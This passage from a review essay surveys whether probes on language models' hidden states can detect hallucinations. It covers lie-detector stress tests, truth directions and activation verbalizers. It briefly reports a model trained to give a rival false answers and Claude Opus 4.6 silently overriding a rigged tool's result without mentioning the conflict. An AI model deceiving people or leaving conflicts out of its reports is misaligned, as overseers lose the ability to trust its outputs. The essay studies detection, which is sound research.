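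They used two cybersecurity tasks. One required a model to recall the catalogue code for a type of attack or software weakness, and the other was a multiple-choice test.

| Task | Model | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, hidden states | AUROC, both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recalling codes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
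| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero, but the hidden states added least on the task where they did best by themselves. The paper's headline gains are about 0.004 and 0.039. The second is Llama's multiple-choice gain, which fell from 0.060 solely because the baseline also received the explanation that Llama wrote with its answer.

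The code-recall result is weaker evidence about made-up facts than it might seem. Li and colleagues counted a response as wrong only if it contained a code that didn't exist, so a real code for the wrong attack counted as correct. The same code could also appear in both the training and the test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the codes scored 0.983, perhaps partly by learning which codes were invented. That left hidden states almost no room to improve the score, which may not be the case for facts that a detector has never encountered.

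*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), another multiple-choice experiment, reports that probes trained on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B picked the right option more often than the models did. Because the probes learned from labelled questions, they could also have corrected habits unrelated to knowledge, such as a preference for one answer letter.

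### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as the output. A single answer contains less information than the probabilities behind it, and those contain less than a combination of probabilities, repeated answers and P(True). Gekhman and colleagues used a stronger baseline than most, but they didn't combine their three output scores or adjust them with labelled examples. Some of their 40% gap might disappear against a baseline like Li and colleagues', but nobody has yet run that comparison on the questions Gekhman and colleagues used. Training on labelled examples may also explain part of a probe's lead, as the fine-tuning experiment in *Cognitive Dissonance* showed.

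Studies also differ in whether they compare answers to different questions or to the same one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, testing hidden states from early in their reasoning. Once the baseline included the difficulty of the question, hidden states added little across questions, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This would reconcile some of the findings, since Li and colleagues compared answers to many questions, with the text of each question in the baseline, whereas Gekhman and colleagues compared only answers to the same question.

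The gap between hidden states and answers also depends on the task. Models often state a county's population correctly, which leaves little for a probe to add, but they do badly on overdue mortgages. The question format matters too. If "Duluth" is option C in a multiple-choice question, the model only has to recognise it, and may choose the right letter even if it would never have produced the name. An open question requires the model to produce the name itself, so there is more room for a gap between what a probe can identify from its hidden states and what it writes.

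The evidence on model size is mixed. In the logic experiment, the probe's advantage almost vanished as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion weights, but on economic statistics it was still large at 70 billion. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the gap varied more among three models of similar size than between Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-32B, so differences in training may matter more than size. None of these studies examined the hidden states of a leading commercial model, because developers seldom give outsiders access to them.

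### Does a better score lead to a better answer?

The evidence that hidden states can help flag wrong answers is fairly strong. In several studies, probes separated right answers from wrong ones well above chance, and Li and colleagues improved detection slightly by adding hidden states to a strong baseline. But hidden states may add little for someone who already has the token probabilities and several answers to the same question.

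Gekhman and colleagues provide the best evidence for selecting answers. They compared right and wrong answers to the same question, used candidates that the models were likely to give, and kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. The multiple-choice probes for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are less clear evidence, because they may only have corrected the models' preference for certain letters. The results in *Cognitive Dissonance* come from questions with two possible answers, so they are weak evidence about questions with thousands.

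The economic statistics don't clearly fit either category. Nobody supplied a list of candidates, and the hidden states led to better numbers than the language model wrote. But those numbers were the linear model's estimates. An estimate of a county's rate of overdue mortgages can be close enough to be useful, whereas the name of someone's spouse can't be usefully approximated.

Eliciting the truth has much weaker support. Sampling many answers and letting a probe choose one can get it from a model, because the model produced every candidate. In the largest test, this scored 2.5 percentage points higher than the model's ordinary answer. The much larger gain, to 32.0%, required the researchers to insert right answers that the model had failed to produce. Reasoning may bring out more of those answers, as it did in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, and it requires no access to hidden states.

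*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that falls between selecting and eliciting, in which the investigator supplies only the first token of the right answer and the model produces the rest. As a control, the investigator also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were about equally probable beforehand. For Halvorsen's birthplace, the investigator might supply "Du" and see whether the model continues with "luth". Success would show that the model can produce most of the name itself, but the investigator would still have to know how the name begins.

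## Do internal signals track truth, or only recall?

Many probes separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but recall could explain much of their success. A model is often right when it recalls something about a person, and has to guess when it recalls nothing. To find out whether a probe detects truth or only recall, researchers need cases where the model recalls something and is still wrong.

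In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues illustrate such a case with Barack Obama. His name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". If the sentence were about where he taught law, the same association would give the right answer. The paper's own example of a correct completion, that Obama "studied in the city of Chicago", is an error of the same kind, because he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. A model with no information about someone called Brenda Johnston might give her birthplace as Portland, but the answer would not come from such an association.

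### Sorting errors by blocking the name

Information about a person can reach the answer only through attention, as the work of Geva and colleagues on recall showed. Cheang and colleagues therefore blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m),

where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the blocking, m is the average of the two, and the sums run over all tokens. D is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing, and at most 0.69.

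Suppose the model gives Minneapolis an 80% probability of being Edith Halvorsen's birthplace, and blocking her name lowers this to 10%. If all other answers are grouped together, D is about 0.28. If blocking her name only lowers the probability from 30% to 25%, D is about 0.002, and the model would have said much the same about anyone.

The researchers set the cut-off at the average D of the model's right answers. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations and the rest unassociated. Their questions asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, which have a single checkable answer. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. That share depends on the cut-off, which is rather strict, since some right answers must fall below it too.

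Associated errors mostly concern well-known people. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the first group and 29% in the second. If users mostly ask about well-known people, they will see associated errors at a higher rate than in the overall count.

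### How well each kind of error shows up

Inside LLaMA, associated errors looked much like right answers. In the later layers, the hidden states at the last token varied widely between subjects for both, because the model had added a lot of information specific to each subject. The hidden states for unassociated errors stayed closer together and formed a separate cluster.

The researchers trained probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on new examples. They also tried three signals that don't require access to hidden states. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA.

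| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal was much worse at detecting associated errors than unassociated ones. At a cut-off of 0.5, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of right answers. When tested on associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of right answers.

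The results for unassociated errors are also less impressive than they look. Wikipedia page views scored 0.87, only 0.06 below the best probe, even though they contain no information about the model or its answer.

The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. They gave it 1,000 errors of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 right answers to keep. It declined 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. The model trained on unassociated errors also declined 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It had learned to decline when it lacked information about the person, which did not help it separate associated errors from right answers.

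Two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. First, the researchers chose the unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the name, and a probe can detect traces of this. They acknowledge the problem for attention, but add that associated errors also resembled right answers in tests that corrupted the hidden states directly. Second, their best probe read only the last layer, whereas middle layers have usually worked better in other studies. It still scored 0.69 on associated errors, clearly above chance. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about truth beyond recall, though too little for a reliable detector.

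### Confident errors about facts the model knows

An associated error may occur because the model never learned the right answer, or because something else displaced it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these two cases in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* by asking three small models each trivia question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none were, and left out the few questions in between.

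They then asked the known questions again with different text before each one. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". With fairly mild changes like this one, the models got 4–14% of the known questions wrong. When the prompt began with three other questions answered incorrectly, the models got 11–24% wrong.

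Another instruction, to be factual regardless of any problems in the text, corrected 9–51% of the errors about known facts but at most 3.2% of those about unknown ones. The distinction is useful because only the errors about unknown facts need an outside source. But correcting errors about known facts hardly counts as recovering a hidden truth, because the models had already given the right answer six times out of six when asked plainly.

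In *HACK*, the same group tried to correct the errors by steering the models along the average difference in internal activity between right and wrong answers. On one set of trivia questions, this corrected only 13–21% of the errors about known facts and 5–7% of those about unknown facts. This counts as eliciting because no one supplied the answers.

Some of these errors about known facts came with high certainty. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, questions and measure, 9–43% of the errors counted as certain. Chat training seemed to make models more certain of their errors. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version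 of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

When the prompt changed, these confident errors recurred on the same questions much more often than chance would predict. For Llama on one set of questions, the confident errors under different prompts overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Checks based on certainty do badly on these errors, almost inevitably, because the researchers selected them for high certainty. It is more informative that ordinary probes lost only a little accuracy on them. In *HACK*, a probe did better still when confident errors made up 65% of the errors in its training data, but the improvement was only one to five percentage points, and many confident errors still got through. Simhi and colleagues also report, in the published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, that a probe-based method beat existing ones on such errors.

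Some detectors therefore fail when the model is certain, but others still work. The model had learned the answer to every question in this test, so a probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting that a subject was unfamiliar. It might instead have detected that recall had failed. That is more specific than detecting unfamiliarity, but it still isn't the same as detecting whether a claim is true.

Larger commercial models also make errors about facts they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, and separately asked two questions about the facts needed to choose correctly. One version of Claude answered both factual questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These errors made up 61% of its wrong choices. Asking for the facts one at a time would have elicited the information the model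 needed, as it did with Hillary Clinton's birthplace.

### The search for a truth direction

If hidden states had a single direction for truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on every other kind. The first well-known attempt to find one came from Burns and colleagues, whose method uses no labelled answers. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They subtracted the average hidden state of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and did the same for "no", so that a probe couldn't simply read the last word. Then they trained a probe to minimise

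loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²,

averaged over all pairs, where p₁ and p₂ are the probe's outputs for the two versions, each between 0 and 1.

The first term of the loss rewards consistency, since if one version is true the other must be false. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything and be perfectly consistent. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Outputs of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero, as do 0 and 1, so the method can find a direction without showing which end means "true".

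It also can't guarantee that the direction has anything to do with truth. Take an arbitrary rule, such as whether the question mentions a river. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version of every question about a river, and does the reverse for all other questions. Its loss is zero, although it contains no information about any answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this for any rule that divides the questions into two groups, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). (Farquhar also led the later work on semantic entropy.)

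In practice, the method's results depend on which features are prominent in the hidden states. When Farquhar and his co-authors added irrelevant words to the questions, the probe often learned to detect those words. When a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the probe often learned the opinion. Burns and colleagues had good results on ordinary questions, where truth may well be the most prominent feature of this kind, but the loss does not guarantee that it is.

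The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a related objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). If a statement is widely believed, its negation usually isn't, just as the negation of a true statement is false. A probe could therefore satisfy the consistency requirement by tracking something other than truth, such as what most people believe, and would then treat a popular misconception as true.

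Labelled examples remove some of this ambiguity. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. One of their methods finds a truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. A direction found on one topic often separated true from false statements on others. Moving hidden states along these directions could also make a model treat a false statement as true, which suggests that the model uses this information. This was stronger evidence for a general truth direction than earlier work had provided, but it came from short, clear statements written by researchers.

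### Negation, counting and arithmetic

Levinstein and Herrmann also found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined this kind of failure in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B by training probes on positive statements about cities and testing them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia."

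In layers 4 to 10, the probes classified positive statements almost perfectly, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, so they ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. A probe that responded to whether the city and country belong together would give this result, because it would score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" highly. A detector could similarly mistake the association between Obama and Chicago for truth.

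In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both positive and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with a general one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Researchers who probed only an early layer could therefore conclude that the model has no general representation of truth, when the model hasn't computed it yet.

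Other failures persisted in later layers. The researchers tested statements that exactly two cities in a list were in a given country. With only two cities listed, the model could check each one, and probes did well. A probe trained on those statements scored only 0.57 on lists of five, but a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the hidden states contained the information along a different direction.

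Probes trained on arithmetic transferred unevenly. One trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on simple statements about cities, despite the difference in subject. But one trained on calculations with two operations scored below 0.65 on calculations with three. Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a simple fact turned the direction almost at right angles to the original. With the question added, though, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts.

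Researchers supplied all of these statements, but a made-up answer comes from the model and tends to be plausible. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more realistic true and false statements, including some from models' own answers to questions. Their tests of two open models partly confirmed the earlier findings, but probes still had trouble with model-generated statements.

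### Truth or the expected answer?

Even when the labels are correct, it can be unclear what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave the rival a false answer every time.

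In conversations with an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so these conversations can't show which of the two a probe is reading. The two are always opposite in conversations with a rival. At the model's last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. Its AUROC for the expected answer was therefore 0.994, because reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth.

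The information was still there, although someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had erased or hidden the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples. The secret value was also in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model retains facts from its training. It does show that a probe trained only on honest answers could be tracking the expected answer.

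von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a broader test. They instructed three models to play characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. The models answered factual questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only facts that the models got right as an assistant, and tested whether earlier probes would mark the character's answers as false.

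Most probes did fairly well at first, but the task had a giveaway, since every false answer followed a prompt that described a character. The researchers therefore put the true answers after the same prompts. They also built three tests in which truth pointed one way and some other property pointed the other:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
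- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
- **Compliance.** The model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

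| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
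| The researchers' new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test. Nearly all scored far below 0.5 on compliance, meaning they consistently ranked a wrong answer that followed the formatting rule above a right one that broke it. The "Did you lie?" probe, based on Cooney's work, fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when true and false answers followed the same prompt. A probe can apparently score high on an ordinary test while mostly detecting something other than truth.

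### The case for better probes

The study in the last row of the table is also the best reply to the critics. Von Klinski and colleagues used a simple linear probe like the others and mainly changed its training data. They trained it on elementary facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, in positive and negated form, and on yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For these questions, the false answer was more likely and also followed the instruction, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting likelihood or obedience.

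Perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising after such training. The character test is more persuasive, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. On two Gemma models as well, the new probe always scored at least 0.900 on that test. But other properties can probably mislead a probe. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

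Defenders can also point to the choice of layer, since the failure on negated statements disappeared in the middle layers of the network. The evidence that larger models help is weaker. Marks and Tegmark found clearer and more general truth directions in larger Llama 2 models. But Poulis and colleagues tested no model with more than nine billion weights, and *HACK* found that Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors about known facts as the 9-billion-weight version. A clearer truth direction wouldn't necessarily prevent those errors or make the model less confident in them.

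I think these replies answer one objection better than the other.

Von Klinski and colleagues' experiments show that a probe can separate a truth the model knows from its contradiction, even when the model is playing a character or following an instruction to answer wrongly. They don't show that a probe can recognise a falsehood when the model doesn't know the true answer, because the researchers discarded every question the models got wrong when answering as an ordinary assistant.

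### Which false claims look different inside the model?

Suppose four models all say that Halvorsen was born in Minneapolis.

The first model has learned nothing about her. Its hidden states probably reflect this, so a probe has a good chance of flagging its answer. But the probe would also flag the correct answer, Duluth, if the model guessed it by luck.

The second reliably answers Duluth when asked plainly, but here it says Minneapolis because the prompt tells it to play a character who believes that. A probe trained on well-chosen data could probably flag this answer too, and rank Duluth above it. "The model knows the truth" is most accurate in this case, but this is also where the user needs a probe least, because a plain question in a new conversation would get the right answer.

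The third has also learned that the answer is Duluth, but answers incorrectly because of seemingly harmless extra text in the prompt. Probes catch some of these errors, including confident ones that would pass a check based on certainty. Asking again without the extra text may work as well as probing, or better.

The fourth model was trained on a lot of text about Halvorsen's bridges in Minneapolis, and its answer draws on that association. Its hidden states look much like those behind a right answer, and even the best probe in the tests by Cheang and colleagues often failed to tell the two apart. If the model had instead learned Minneapolis from a widely copied mistake, a probe might have even less to detect, and only a source outside the model could show that the answer was wrong.

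## How useful are these checks on real answers?

Most of the tests described so far used questions with one short answer. But people also ask chatbots to explain a court case or a diagnosis, and the reply may contain fifty claims, most of them true. A warning about the whole reply is of little use then. A checker has to identify which names, dates or figures are wrong without also flagging many correct ones.

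### Scoring an answer word by word

The thorough way to check a long answer is to split it into separate claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a model compare the claim with the evidence. The sentence "Halvorsen, who was born in Minneapolis in 1921, designed two bridges for the highway department" contains at least four claims. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) that a single sentence may produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. That is too slow and expensive to do while the answer is appearing on the screen.

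The researchers therefore used web searches only to produce training data. They asked models about research topics, famous people, publications and landmark court cases, and told them to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each entity (a name, date, citation or similar item) as supported, unsupported or unsettled for lack of information. Unsupported and unsettled entities counted as invented.

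An entity occupies particular tokens, whereas a claim may be spread over a whole sentence, so a probe can learn to score each token as the model produces it. The entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be confined to a few of them, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The simplest version is a linear probe, which adds almost no computation. Another version also trains adapters, small additions to the model's weights that improve detection but can change what the model writes.

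The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first three columns of figures are AUROCs, and the last shows how many errors the probe with adapters caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
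| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

Both probes beat semantic entropy on every test, including medical and maths questions from collections outside their training data. But the best probe missed 5% of the wrong trivia answers and 28% of the invented entities in long factual answers, so quiz results can overstate how well a probe works on long answers. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

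Probes also worked on text written by a different model. When Obeso and colleagues had one model read another's answers, the AUROC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of the score for a model checking its own. They take this as evidence that different models share signals of factuality. It also makes it less likely that the probes were detecting a model's awareness of having made something up, since a model reading another's invented name didn't invent it. Probes on larger models did better, perhaps because those models store more knowledge, although their adapters were also larger.

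These scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors, so a probe is scored as correct when it repeats those errors. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Another weakness is that many false claims contain no invented entity. Minneapolis exists, and so does Halvorsen in the example, but the connection between them is false. The labelling system sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably cover them. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network and reports better detection, but it also focuses on entities.

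Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to stop a model mid-answer. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When they replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above a cut-off, the share of attempted questions it got right rose. But reducing hallucination meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

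### When all the repeated answers agree

Some errors come out the same every time, so repeating the question doesn't reveal them. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how often models make such errors on questions about company accounts, and tested whether a probe can catch them. Three models with eight or nine billion weights had to find the relevant figures in an extract from a real filing and calculate a change, ratio or share. An answer counted as confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it.

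On about 6,100 questions from the FinQA collection, 15–23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Confident errors made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14% from Gemma 2 9B and 5% from Llama 3.1 8B. Wang compared probes with two signals that take little computation, token probabilities and P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. The AUROCs below are for confident answers only.

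| Signal | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Trained combination of output signals | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
| Probe before the answer begins | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

The probe beats the best single output signal by 0.13–0.15 in all three models. Chance is somewhat too low a baseline for the probe, because in a pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.625 over all answers using only surface features of the text. Most of the probe's lead was also present before the model began its answer, so much of what the probe detects is how likely the model is to fail on the question.

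The probe didn't carry over to another set of financial questions, TAT-QA. Its AUROC fell by 0.07–0.16 when it was trained on either set and tested on the other, and it then usually did worse than the output signals. A firm would need new training data for each kind of task.

These errors also differ from an invented birthplace because the prompt contained the figures the model needed. The most common confident error was a wrong calculation from the right figures. On those errors, the probe scored 0.70–0.74, while the combined output signals scored 0.50–0.56. The study is therefore good evidence that hidden states can reveal errors that repeated questioning misses, but weaker evidence that they can reveal errors caused by gaps in a model's memory.

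Wang then supposed that a human reviewer could check only a fifth of the answers. For Qwen3-8B, using the probe to choose which answers to check caught 45% of all the errors, compared with 38% for the combined output signals, 37% for P(True) and 20% for a random choice. About 30% of this model's answers were wrong, so if it gave a thousand answers, the reviewer would check 200 and find about 135 of the roughly 300 errors, leaving about 165 undetected. For Llama, the probe caught no more errors than the combined output signals did.

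### What a warning is worth

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the value of a warning does. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a detector catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 80 false claims and 90 true ones, so only 80 of its 170 warnings, or 47%, are right. Among the 830 claims it passes, 20 are false, or 2.4%. In general,

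share of warnings that are right = qr ÷ (qr + (1 − q)f),

where q is the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims caught, and f the share of true claims wrongly flagged. The next table keeps the same detector and changes only how often the model is wrong.

| False claims per 1,000 | Claims flagged | Warnings that are right | False among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 310 | 77% | 8.7% |
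| 100 | 170 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 128 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 0.2% |

If ten in every thousand claims were false, a user who checked every warning would find the claim correct more than nine times out of ten, and might well stop checking them. For half of the warnings to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 0.8% of true claims, instead of 10%, while still catching 80% of the false ones.

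Which row applies depends on the model and, at least as much, on the questions and instructions. The rates given earlier ran from 4.2% for a then-unreleased Google model to 76.7% for GPT-5-mini when it had a reason to guess. Wang's three models got 30–40% of the FinQA questions wrong. Test builders choose questions that are difficult for models, and none of these figures is the share of false claims in an ordinary long answer. I would guess the lower rows of the table are closer for the best current models on everyday subjects.

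The table's figures also depend on the detector working equally well on whatever errors remain. It probably won't, since larger models make fewer inconsistent guesses but still repeat some errors consistently, and detectors do much worse on errors where the model's internal activity resembles its activity when recalling a fact.

At 100 false claims per thousand, a reply with 50 claims would contain five false ones on average. The detector would flag four of them, along with four or five true ones. This is useful because it cuts the error rate among the remaining claims by about three quarters and reduces the number worth looking up from 1,000 to 170 per thousand. But a reader still couldn't treat an unmarked passage as verified, because 50 claims that all passed the check would have about a 70% chance of including a false one, if the errors are independent.

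### Turning a hidden state into words

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Some newer tools use a second language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary prose. In principle, the description could reveal a fact or a sign of uncertainty that is missing from the answer and that nobody had thought to look for.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present Anthropic's version. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to compute the original hidden state. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The measure of success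 is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean hidden state),

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean. The trained systems reached 0.6–0.8.

The descriptions can be informative. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. A separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

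However, training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, not for being true, and the verbalizer is itself a language model that can fill gaps with plausible text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it claimed that the passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme held up, but only 28% of those about a named entity and 24% of those about a detail. The descriptions are therefore an unreliable source for specific facts such as a birthplace.

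Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, because those can be checked against the text itself. There is no comparable text for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

The Alignment Forum post tested how much the reconstruction depends on accurate descriptions. Before the main training, both parts learn from example descriptions in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking at a given point in a text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained one system on ordinary examples and another on examples that Claude had deliberately made false.

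| Starting examples | Reconstruction score | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

A good reconstruction score evidently doesn't guarantee a true description. The second system reconstructed the hidden states almost as well as the first, although nearly everything it wrote was implausible. This is probably partly because both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which provides most of what the reconstructor needs. In the first system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training, though training did remove some useless material, such as a professed love of Carthage that the researchers had planted in Claude's examples. The researchers used a small model and little data, and Anthropic's own system was far more accurate, so these percentages don't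 apply to it.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Even a true description might not come from the model under study. Suppose a large model has learned from the obituary that Halvorsen was born in Duluth, and a researcher uses it to describe the hidden states of a small model that was not trained on the obituary. The small model's hidden states encode only that the question is about Halvorsen's birthplace, and the large model supplies "Duluth" from its own weights. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the small model had stored the birthplace.

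*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier methods. One trains a model to answer questions about hidden states, and the other, Patchscopes, needs no training. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations, the trained method averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model also averaged 64% when it read the text without any hidden states. Success on those questions therefore didn't show that the method had read anything from inside the model.

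The researchers then invented people and trained a model on their biographies, giving it facts that the describing model lacked. In one set, the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by each person's name, and the trained method named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up countries, foods and games, both methods scored zero on every question, though the model under study had learned the answers.

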